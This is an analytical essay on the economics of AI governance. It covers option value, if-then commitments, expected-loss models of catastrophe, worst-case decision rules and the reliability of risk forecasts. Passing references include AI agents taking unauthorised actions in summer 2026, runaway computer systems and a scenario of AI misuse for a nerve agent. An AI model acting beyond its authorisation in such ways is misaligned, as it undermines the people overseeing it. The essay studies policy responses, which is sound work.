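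Other assumptions weaken or reverse this advice. Pindyck describes a model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which pollution never disappears. If the government can recover everything it spends on the policy, the faster it expects to learn, the less pollution it should allow at first. If it can't recover some of the spending, uncertainty may favour either more or less pollution.

In AI policy, both harms and rules can be hard to reverse. Nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, after a thief has copied them. And rules can outlive their purpose. *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the legal research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), gives the example of a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress had passed it (Winter and Bullock, 2026). A new agency may be just as hard to undo,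 since companies build their procedures around it and its staff and supporters will resist abolition.

Pindyck adds that adopting a policy is rarely a now-or-never decision. A government can often start with a limited measure, and the argument for AI testing and response capacity is largely that a government should start this way.

### Three policies compared

The value of a limited start depends on the odds and the costs, as some invented figures in arbitrary units illustrate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody restricts it, the loss is 200. Restricting it prevents the loss but forgoes benefits worth 40, whether or not the system is dangerous. A government can spend 3 to build the capacity to test for the danger in time and act on it. For simplicity, assume the test is never wrong.

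| Policy | Cost if dangerous (10%) | Cost if safe (90%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 | 0 | 20 |
| Restrict now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Build capacity, restrict only if danger appears | 43 | 3 | 7 |
| Build capacity, but learn nothing in time | 203 | 3 | 23 |

Building capacity costs 3, plus a 10% chance of paying 40, for an average of 7. That is 13 less than doing nothing, the better of the two simpler policies. If nothing can be learned in time, the government does nothing and has wasted the 3. Most real programmes would fall between these two results. The capacity is worth buying if it has more than about a 19% chance (3/16) of producing a timely warning that leads to action.

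The odds of danger still matter, but people can disagree widely about them and reach the same decision. With these costs, building capacity beats both doing nothing and restricting now if the chance of danger is between 1.9% and 92.5%. A minister who puts the chance at 5% and one who puts it at 50% would disagree about restricting the system today, but both should pay for the capacity. A minister who puts it at 1% should refuse, because doing nothing would cost 2 on average and building capacity would cost 3.4.

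The government's gain from spending 3 depends on what it would otherwise have done. If it would have done nothing, it gains protection from the loss of 200, which counts as expected loss prevented, not option value. If it would have restricted the system at once, it avoids an unnecessary restriction nine times out of ten. This is worth 36 on average, and even a person who cares only about economic growth should value it.

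### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock have turned this reasoning into a programme for governments, based on four assumptions. They assume that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that brings changes at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, is a real possibility within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that a technology that powerful, with military uses, will eventually need some government oversight, and that building institutions that can provide it will take years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

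They don't try to prove the first assumption. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) extends the period to about 15 years and calls the case "overwhelmingly strong" for anyone who sees "even a small chance" of such systems. The smallest chance that justifies the capacity depends on what it costs and how well it works, and in the example above, 1% was too small.

Many of the proposed measures would give governments better information. Developers would publish their safety policies and confidentially report more sensitive matters, including incidents, to a federal agency. Auditors would check whether the policies were adequate and whether companies followed them. The law would protect employees who warned the government of a serious danger, even if no law had been broken. Government institutes and independent bodies such as METR would test more models.

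Other measures would help governments act on what they learned. Winter and Bullock want agencies to hire more experts than their current work requires, and suggest a reserve corps of private-sector specialists for emergencies. They also want secure channels for passing information between agencies and allied countries, and security standards that would make model weights harder to steal. A government that finds a dangerous capability before release can delay the release, but this achieves much less if a foreign power already has a copy of the model.

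They expect all this to place very little burden on companies. As evidence, they cite a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned. They say it would have required about five companies to email the Bureau of Industry and Security, a US government agency, once every few months. This understates the burden somewhat, because it leaves out the work of preparing the emails and answering follow-up questions. They acknowledge that audits would be more burdensome.

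Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update. Their example is California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying base model. An agency could have revised the threshold fairly quickly, but the legislature would have needed a new bill.

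Winter and Bullock ask governments to hold back from stronger measures for now. They oppose a ban on AI research and licensing that would allow only systems already proven safe. They also oppose broad federal laws that would stop American states from regulating AI before Congress has settled on its own approach. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove such a provision from a bill. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so they doubt that it would quickly reverse a ban on state rules or pass federal rules to replace them.

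This position differs from the case for everyday benefits, because Winter and Bullock accept that their measures would be mostly redundant if AI progress levelled off. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, cites their essay but wants policies that both increase option value and do good across as many futures as possible. A policy that meets his standard is easier to defend to people who reject the first assumption.

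### If-then commitments

One way to keep an option open is to decide beforehand when to use it. An *if-then commitment* is a rule that takes effect only when a specified trigger occurs, usually when a model reaches a measured capability. For example, a developer might agree that if tests show its model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, it will not release the model until independent testers have failed to get that help from it. Someone who thinks models will never reach this level can accept the commitment without expecting it to restrict anything, while someone who expects it next year gets a safeguard. The commitment only works with evaluations, because without them nobody would know whether the model had reached the trigger.

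LawAI (2026) explains that people who want regulation might accept a delay if they trusted their opponents to regulate later, but they often don't. Setting a date in law is of limited help because AI may advance faster or slower than legislators expect. LawAI proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a safety law takes effect once AI has made compliance cheap.

In LawAI's sample text, a law against exporting models with certain risky capabilities would take effect once the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could tell which models the law covers. The system would have to keep false positives and false negatives to 1% each, cost companies no more than $10,000 per model and summarise its analysis for a human reviewer. This would spare small companies compliance costs that only large ones could afford.

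This trigger depends on the cost of complying with the law, so a dangerous model could arrive before the law takes effect. LawAI replies that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. A bigger weakness, which LawAI admits, is that the sample text doesn't require the secretary to make the determination. An administration that disliked the law could delay it much longer than its drafters intended.

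### Policies designed to produce evidence

Governments can also choose rules partly for the evidence those rules will produce. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on regulating advanced AI. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend several forms of "evidence-generating policy" because current evidence is limited and these policies would better inform later decisions.

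They suggest, for example, a system for reporting harms that occur after people start using a model. If the reports revealed a problem that an existing regulator could handle, California might not need a new AI law. They also recommend a safe harbour, which would legally protect outside evaluators who test models in good faith. Without it, a researcher who tries to get past a model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of service and risk a ban or a lawsuit.

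Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave and the history of other industries as evidence, along with past harms. This matters for option value, because a government that recognised only observed harm would always learn of a danger after the damage had begun. They also want ways to revise the thresholds that determine which companies a rule covers, or to replace the measure if it stops being useful.

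They warn, however, that early choices about a technology can have lasting effects, and cite the internet as an example. If they are right, delay can have lasting effects too, because companies keep building while officials gather evidence. Winter and Bullock, by contrast, think the US government's hands-off approach to the internet has aged fairly well. Reporting rules are reasonable on either view, because they give a government some early influence over practice and would be easy to repeal later.

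### When the option is worth little

Keeping an option open is useless if the government will never use it. This is awkward for Winter and Bullock, who say Congress has proved totally incapable of passing AI legislation. An agency might detect a danger and report it promptly, and Congress might still do nothing. People may also disagree about whether it is time to act, and those who profit from delay can keep asking for more evidence, as tobacco companies did for decades. Bullock concedes that he can't promise agreement on when regulating advanced AI becomes a national security imperative.

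The unauthorised agent actions that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 were an early test. At an event in August, LawAI's head of US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and well-defined government response capabilities, all before the next major incident. These requests are sensible, but they are mostly for more capacity. If advocates respond to each warning by asking for better warnings, the capacity will never lead to the restrictions that justified building it. One summer is too short to show whether this is a pattern.

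Proponents can answer that governments should settle part of the response beforehand, for example through if-then commitments. That is hard to reconcile with how Winter and Bullock reply to critics who fear abuse. They say their main measures "aren't weighty substantive authorities", but an agency with no substantive authority may learn that a model is dangerous and still be unable to stop its release. Giving it that power would make the option more valuable and easier to misuse.

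Even a government willing to act may learn of the danger too late. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, points out that delaying an action can gradually reduce its benefits or miss the moment when it would have worked. Suppose the capacity in the three-policy example gives a warning only after half the damage has occurred. Its average cost then rises from 7 to 17, not much less than the 20 for doing nothing.

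Winter and Bullock expect AI to improve quickly and think people are bad at reacting to exponential growth. They point out that epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu. They see this as a reason to start building capacity now, since hiring experts and setting up secure channels takes time. But if AI improves as fast as they fear, a clear warning might come too late for a legislature to pass a law before serious harm occurs. They answer that a well-informed government would at least respond less heavy-handedly in an emergency than an unprepared one. That is plausible, but it supports preparation in general better than it supports postponing every restriction.

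An agency built to keep options open might also close some of them. Libertarian critics worry that a government with a new power will look for reasons to use it. In *Import AI 456*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such rules would cover, agrees with all of Winter and Bullock's recommendations but shares some of this concern. He notes that a sufficiently motivated government can use an authority far more forcefully than its drafters imagined.

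Winter and Bullock do not propose expanding emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, because the government could misuse such powers. They cite a dispute in which, as they see it, the US Department of War punished Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation by misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They also note that people might want the government to have these powers in a real emergency.

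They rely on supervision by Congress and the White House to restrain agencies, although White House supervision offers little protection if the White House is abusing the power. They also suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Their best reply is that some capacities protect citizens without giving the state much new power over them. For example, an agency that becomes very good at testing models for dangerous abilities is hard to use against political opponents.

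In the three-policy example, building the agency is better than doing nothing as long as the agency imposes needless restrictions in less than about 36% of the cases where the system is safe. That leaves room for a good deal of ordinary bureaucratic excess, but it doesn't account for deliberate abuse. A government that used its control of AI to entrench itself could do far more damage than the loss of 40 that the example assigns to a restriction.

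Flexibility also has a democratic drawback. A government can change rules faster if it lets agencies skip public consultation or decide matters that a legislature would otherwise settle, but the public then has less influence over the rules. Winter and Bullock accept that this requires a compromise, but they argue that an unprepared government is more likely to take drastic and undemocratic measures in a crisis, such as banning private development of advanced AI and replacing it with a secret military project.

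Some critics would rather have governments license private bodies to oversee AI companies, since such bodies could adapt more quickly than a ministry. Winter and Bullock support versions of this idea but say it still requires a competent public office to supervise the private overseers. An industry group also can't force a company to follow its standards.

### How much an option can be worth

In an early copy of their essay, Winter and Bullock call on governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping options open. Clark quotes a more cautious version, with "extraordinary" in place of "almost unlimited". Winter and Bullock reason that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify it many times over.

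Option value alone can't justify unlimited spending. Suppose the possible loss in the three-policy example is 200,000 instead of 200. Doing nothing would then cost 20,000 on average, but any sensible government would at least restrict the system, which costs only 40. Building capacity saves 33 compared with restricting at once, and even free and perfect capacity would save only 36. A government can also tolerate less error as the possible loss grows. If the test missed the danger once in a hundred times, the misses alone would cost 200 on average, five times as much as restricting the system immediately.

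Very large spending on capacity therefore makes sense only if restriction would also be enormously expensive. Winter and Bullock believe it would be, because advanced AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research if democracies held back. If restriction costs 40,000 and the possible loss is 200,000, perfect capacity is worth up to 16,000. But if a pause in AI development would cost little, the same possible loss is a reason to restrict the technology now.

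## The case from the worst outcome

Some people who want more AI evaluation, monitoring and incident response put little weight on everyday savings or on keeping options open. They think an AI catastrophe could kill billions of people, so a programme that makes one even slightly less likely is worth more than it costs. They accept that a refund monitor saves money, but they worry that officials who justify a programme by its savings in ordinary years will choose the measures that save the most in those years, which may be the wrong measures for the worst case.

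Suppose a government can spend $10 million a year on one of two projects. A monitor for payment fraud would save $15 million a year. A laboratory that tests whether AI models can help someone design a virus would save nothing in an ordinary year, but it would lower the yearly chance of a $100 trillion loss by one in a million, which is worth $100 million a year on average. An official who counts only everyday benefits will buy the monitor and can point to the savings afterwards. If the one-in-a-million figure is right, the laboratory is a much better purchase, but nobody could confirm that figure by watching the laboratory work.

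### Expected loss

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied this arithmetic to several possible disasters in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. In one, a particle accelerator in New York would create a form of matter that consumed the Earth. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure that comes to roughly $100,000 for each person then alive. If the accelerator had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing extinction each year, the expected loss would be $60 million a year, and he thought this should be counted as a cost of running it.

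He also used the calculation to find a break-even point. At his valuation, a $100 million programme with no other benefits makes sense only if it lowers the yearly chance of extinction by at least one in six million.

Under expected-loss reasoning, a one-in-ten-million chance of losing $600 trillion is as bad as losing $60 million for certain. Many people would rather lose the $60 million, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than fires cost them on average. On that view, a government should be willing to pay at least the expected loss to remove a risk of catastrophe.

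### Jones's model

US government agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million. This is the total a group of people would pay to prevent one death among them on average, not the price of any particular person's life. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, the total is $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the US economy produces per person each year.

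Jones (2025) builds an economic model on this arithmetic in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* The $100,000 covers all the years a person has left, so if the danger comes once in the next ten or twenty years, that amount could justify spending 5–10% of income annually, before accounting for how well the spending works. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%, though Jones admits there is little reason to think that was the right amount.

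In the model, people choose how much to consume and how much to spend on safety before a single moment of danger at the end of a period. Spending lowers the risk of extinction like this:

Risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, x is spending, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1%, half of the risk is removable, and the danger arrives in ten years. He sets α so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable share. He gives no weight to future generations.

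The table shows the best level of spending in the March 2025 draft of the paper, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 |
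| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5 |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing the risk at random from between 0% and 2% and varying the other main assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in 33.1%, because the risk was very small or the spending didn't work well enough. It would also be zero if the baseline risk were 0.1%, so Jones isn't claiming that even a tiny chance of extinction justifies spending.

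The headline figure of 15.8% of GDP is hard to reconcile with the $100,000 it started from. Spending that share for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model includes the safety benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years of lost consumption are included, the first dollar of spending in the baseline brings about 42 cents of benefit, so the best level of spending is zero. The risk would have to exceed about 2.4% for any spending to be worthwhile. That is still below the median of 5% or 10% that AI researchers gave in a survey Jones cites, so his conclusion may hold for people who share their view.

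The result also depends on α, and Jones has no data on how well safety spending works. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones couldn't say exactly what the right number was. Evaluation is also not separated in the model from other ways of spending the money.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Some of the best-known arguments for preventing catastrophes come from longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's distant future. They point out that extinction would prevent an enormous number of people from ever living. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think governments shouldn't rely on this argument. Many voters don't believe that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss. The argument would also justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. A government might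 have to pay researchers large salaries to abandon slightly risky work, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation.

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify large spending just by counting the deaths of their own citizens. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of one from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

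Shulman and Thornley propose a package of preventive measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and they assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7% a year, as if the government paid every cost at once and got every benefit ten years later, which leaves $646 billion. The package passes a cost-benefit test even if only Americans alive today count, because they would receive about 80% of the benefit.

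These assumptions about money are cautious, but the 0.1-point reduction is a judgement, and everything else depends on it. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but provides no evidence for it.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, and most of the rest goes to biological defences. The case for biological defences is firmer because pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the biological measures cost. AI has no comparable record, so a reader could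 accept the package as a whole and still doubt the AI part.

### When the average has no limit

Posner, Jones, and Shulman and Thornley put a finite price on catastrophe. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, showed that under some common assumptions the expected loss has no upper limit. He called this the "dismal theorem".

His argument starts from how little people know about extremes. Suppose an analyst knows that a quantity follows a bell curve and knows its average. If she also knows its standard deviation, a measure of spread, the chance of a result ten standard deviations above the average is about one in 130 billion trillion. If she has to estimate the standard deviation from nine observations, the chance of a result that far out is about one in 560,000, because the true spread may be much wider than her estimate. The distribution in the second case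 has a *fat tail*, meaning that the probabilities fall slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to someone who is poor. Economists often set its value at C^(−η), where C is a person's consumption and η measures how sharply the value rises as consumption falls. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to 1% of today's level as it is today.

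Damage can be modelled as a series of steps, each of which cuts consumption to a tenth and so makes a dollar 100 times as valuable. If each step is 1,000 times less likely than the one before, it adds a tenth as much to the average value of a dollar, and the total stays finite. If each step is only ten times less likely, it adds ten times as much, and the total grows without limit. With a fat tail, the probabilities fall more and more slowly, so the value of a dollar eventually rises faster than they fall. In theory, society should then give up almost everything it has today to secure a little more consumption in the worst futures.

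Weitzman didn't recommend this. He showed that an analyst can make the total finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, but the answer then depends heavily on the minimum she chooses. He concluded that cost-benefit analysis of such dangers is much less precise than it looks. He also thought the problem affected a handful of other threats, including runaway computer systems.

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Otherwise, the expected loss is finite. He found the second condition implausible because it implies that people would pay any amount to avoid even the smallest chance of ruin, yet they accept a small risk of death whenever they cross a road. He also pointed out that a society can change course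 as it learns.

Nordhaus is right that analysts can't use the theorem to set a budget. For AI, valuing each life at $10 million makes the possible loss finite, at least for people alive today. Weitzman's point about small samples is harder to dismiss. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so the data can't support the assumption that losses will stay close to those of past incidents.

### Planning around the worst case

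Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, has tried to work out when governments should plan around the worst case instead of averaging over every outcome. He considers *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks it is usually a poor rule, because almost any decision could end terribly and a government that always followed it could hardly act.

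In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), however, Sunstein defends the rule for decisions where officials cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, and where the worst outcome is catastrophic and much worse under one option than under another. Avoiding that outcome must also not require giving up too much or create a catastrophic risk of its own. A $100 million programme easily meets the first of these two requirements, but a long ban on advanced AI might not, since the AI might have prevented a pandemic.

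But maximin counts against evaluation and incident response, because no test or alarm can guarantee that a catastrophe won't happen. The worst outcome with the programme is a catastrophe plus a $100 million bill, which is slightly worse than a catastrophe alone. A government that followed maximin strictly would therefore refuse to pay. The rule can support measures that eliminate the worst outcome, but justifying a measure that only makes it less likely requires some claim about how likely it is.

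Arguments about likelihood face the objection that tiny probabilities of vast losses could justify anything. Philosophers call one version "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you a fortune tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small the chance that he isn't, he can promise a fortune large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. In the same way, an advocate with no evidence for a danger can always make acting on it look worthwhile by claiming that the possible losses are larger.

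Limiting the possible loss answers most of this. If 8 billion people are each worth $10 million, the largest possible loss is $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is an expected loss of only $80,000. The limit disappears if all possible future people count, which is another reason to prefer Shulman and Thornley's version of the argument. Their version also concerns a risk of around 1%, which most people take seriously when they buy insurance or agree to surgery.

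### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose resilience programme relies on everyday defences, question the 1% itself. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that insurers can calculate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from orbits and craters, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on ordinary questions, put it at 0.38%.

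Experience will not settle the disagreement soon either. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.01%. The first then expects ten years without a catastrophe with 90% probability, and the second with 99.9%. Ten such years would raise the second forecaster's credibility relative to the first by only about 10%, even though their estimates differ a hundredfold.

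Two recent surveys of the field support part of this criticism. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. (This is Krystal Jackson, not the Jackson who wrote RAND's reports on resilience.) It describes how nuclear engineers in the 1970s estimated the chance of a reactor accident by breaking the accident into smaller events, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing, and combining their probabilities. The method works when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail. AI systems do too many things in too many settings for that, and their reasoning is opaque. The survey finds that writers on AI catastrophe have produced increasingly sophisticated scenarios but have few methods for assigning probabilities to them, so the scenarios are hard to use for setting priorities. The EU's code of practice for advanced AI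 tells developers to use "state of the art" methods without defining the term.

Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Neither survey recommends abandoning numerical estimates, though. Jackson, Raman and colleagues want better ones and describe a method that states its assumptions and gives broad bands of risk instead of a single figure.

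Defenders of forecasting reply that if the probabilities are too unreliable to show that strict rules are necessary, they are also too unreliable to show that such rules are unnecessary. A government that spends nothing on prevention is still betting that the risk is low. This is a good reply to anyone who treats an unknown risk as zero, but it is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who want policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Their criticism is strongest against calculations like Jones's, where halving a guess about the risk almost halves the recommended spending.

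### Disaster stories for insurers

Insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. Under a US government programme for terrorism insurance, officials asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. They also specified the wind and how far the contamination would spread. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same for AI.

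In the scheme proposed by Carpenter and colleagues, an agency writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist gets an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it in the New York subway. Underwriters, who should be independent of the writers, estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost. The agency combines these estimates with data on real incidents, publishes the result and starts on another story. Carpenter and colleagues see this as a remedy for what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. A programme that chose its measures from records of everyday AI failures would have this problem.

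They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. Writing stories moves events from the last group into the imagined one. If an imagined event happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, its expected annual loss is λ × ξ. An analyst who doesn't write stories still has a probability π of thinking of the event by chance, so on average she underestimates the loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. For example, if the event has a 1% chance each year and would cost $50 billion, its expected loss is $500 million a year. If the analyst has a 20% chance of thinking of it, her estimates will be $400 million a year too low on average.

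The formula assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors, but only ones that cancel out, so they add noise to the estimate without biasing it. If every underwriter has read the same alarming articles, or has the same faith in AI companies, the errors won't cancel. The model also assumes that the average loss from each kind of catastrophe is finite, which excludes Weitzman's problem.

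The example from terrorism insurance supports only half of the proposal, because officials asked the insurers how much the bomb would cost them, not how likely it was. Insurers know how to estimate the damage from a given disaster. But Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can estimate the probability of an AI disaster, and underwriters have no special data on it. Detailed stories might make their estimates worse, since psychologists have found that people often judge a vivid, specific event to be more likely than the general category that includes it. Carpenter and colleagues expect the opposite in some cases, where a specific story restrains people who overestimate a vague danger. Even if the probabilities remain guesses, a government would learn from the stories what it needs to prepare for.

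### A regret calculation for AI labs

Minimax regret, which chooses the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall in hindsight, doesn't weight the possible futures. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies it to a regulator who sets how an AI company divides its computing power among making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. The regulator has to decide before anyone knows how well safety research works.

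Gan's scenario starts with 50% allocated to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. If nothing changes, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Gan assumes the 75% figure and says the results describe one scenario rather than estimate real probabilities. The regulator cannot cut service to customers by more than a fixed amount or delay progress by more than 12 months.

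Gan considers 13 versions of how safety research might work. In each, a rule's regret is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the best rule for that version. A computer compared 11,804 ways of dividing the computing power. If customers can use all the capacity freed at the end of the 18 months, the winning rule leaves capability research at 50%, raises safety to 14.5% and gives customers the remaining 35.5%. The table shows four of the 13 versions.

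| How safety research works | Risk with no change | Risk under the winning rule | Regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0.0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0.0 |
| Improves with more computing power, but also speeds up capability | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |
| Baseline, but danger continues after the 18 months | 99.98% | 99.3% | 0.0 |

The regulator loses very little by committing early, unless safety research also makes models more capable. But the risk can be high even when regret is low. In the bottom row, a catastrophe is almost certain, and regret is zero only because even a fully informed regulator couldn't have done better with the rules available.

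Gan's example also shows that minimax regret doesn't remove the need for probabilities. The regulator doesn't have to say which of the 13 versions is most likely, but each includes an assumed chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks that chance is one in 10,000 would want to know whether the regulator should be taking anything from customers. The rule takes the spending limit as given, so it can't settle that question.

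### Breaking even on catastrophe

Break-even analysis requires less. Suppose the programme costs $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion, and has no everyday benefits. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, lowering the decade's chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion. The programme therefore breaks even if it lowers that chance by about one in 650,000. The table shows what share of the risk from AI it would have to remove to break even.

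| Chance of an AI catastrophe this decade | Share of the risk the programme must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 0.001% | 15% |
| 0.0001% | More than all of it |

These shares are far smaller than those in the earlier example of a $1 trillion loss, because a catastrophe that killed five-ninths of all Americans would cost more than a thousand times as much. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the AI experts' 3% is about 0.4% a decade and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05%. The programme would have to remove about 0.04% of the risk on the experts' figure and 0.3% on the superforecasters'. Both reductions sound easy to achieve, which makes some of the dispute about probabilities irrelevant.

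They may not be. If Jones is right that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate only half of the removable risk, $1 billion would remove about 0.001% of the total, which is too little in every row of the table. Shulman and Thornley assume that each dollar removes roughly ten times as much risk as Jones assumes. A well-chosen test might remove more risk per dollar than either assumption implies, but no one has measured how much risk any evaluation or response team removes.

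An effect of one in 650,000 is also too small to distinguish from no effect, or from a harmful one. If reassuring test results led a company to release a dangerous model it would otherwise have held back, the programme could raise the risk by more than it was supposed to lower it. Supporters of the worst-case argument therefore need evidence that evaluation and incident response reduce the risk, and the size of the possible loss is not evidence of that.

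## The case against spending more

Some critics of more spending think governments would pay too much, or too early, for protection that companies and their customers can arrange themselves. Others fear AI more than most supporters do, and think tests and response plans make it easier for companies to continue work that governments should stop.

### Prediction and recovery

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished two ways of dealing with danger. *Anticipation* means predicting a harm and preventing it, for example by banning a risky drug. *Resilience* means coping with harms after they appear and learning from them, for example with a drug industry that can quickly find treatments for new diseases. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience was usually better, because planners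 often guess wrong about where the danger lies and forbidding an experiment prevents anyone from learning from it.

His distinction favours incident response over predictive testing. In an invented example, an AI agent could fail in 100 ways, and five of those failures will happen in its first year. Unless stopped, each will last ten days and cost $1 million. Testing for one kind of failure costs $50,000, so a company with $1 million to spend can test for 20 of them. On average it will catch one of the five and save $1 million. If it instead spends the money on a team that stops every failure after four days, it saves 60% of the $5 million in damage, or $3 million, and the team doesn't need to know which failures are coming. But if testers could tell in advance which five to look for, they could prevent all the damage for $250,000.

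The better choice therefore depends on how well people can predict failures and whether they can recover from them. Wildavsky held that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written a few days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, he denied that the accident refuted this view. Nuclear engineers learned a great deal from the accident, but they could do so because it did little physical harm outside the plant. A response team is worth much less against a virus that has already spread around the world.

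People who want more spending can accept part of Wildavsky's argument. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that leading developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as capability tests and limits on release, and neglect how companies and governments would coordinate if prevention failed. Mengesha wants to add response capacity without cutting prevention, which he still considers the better investment against human extinction.

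Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that people should be free to try new technologies by default. He thinks anyone who wants to restrict a technology should first have to show that it would cause serious harm, and that courts and regulators can deal with other problems as they arise. This is an argument against laws that require companies to test models before release, but not against voluntary tests or a public team that helps after an incident. His rule also depends on someone being able to show serious harm, and for a new AI model much of the evidence would have to come from tests.

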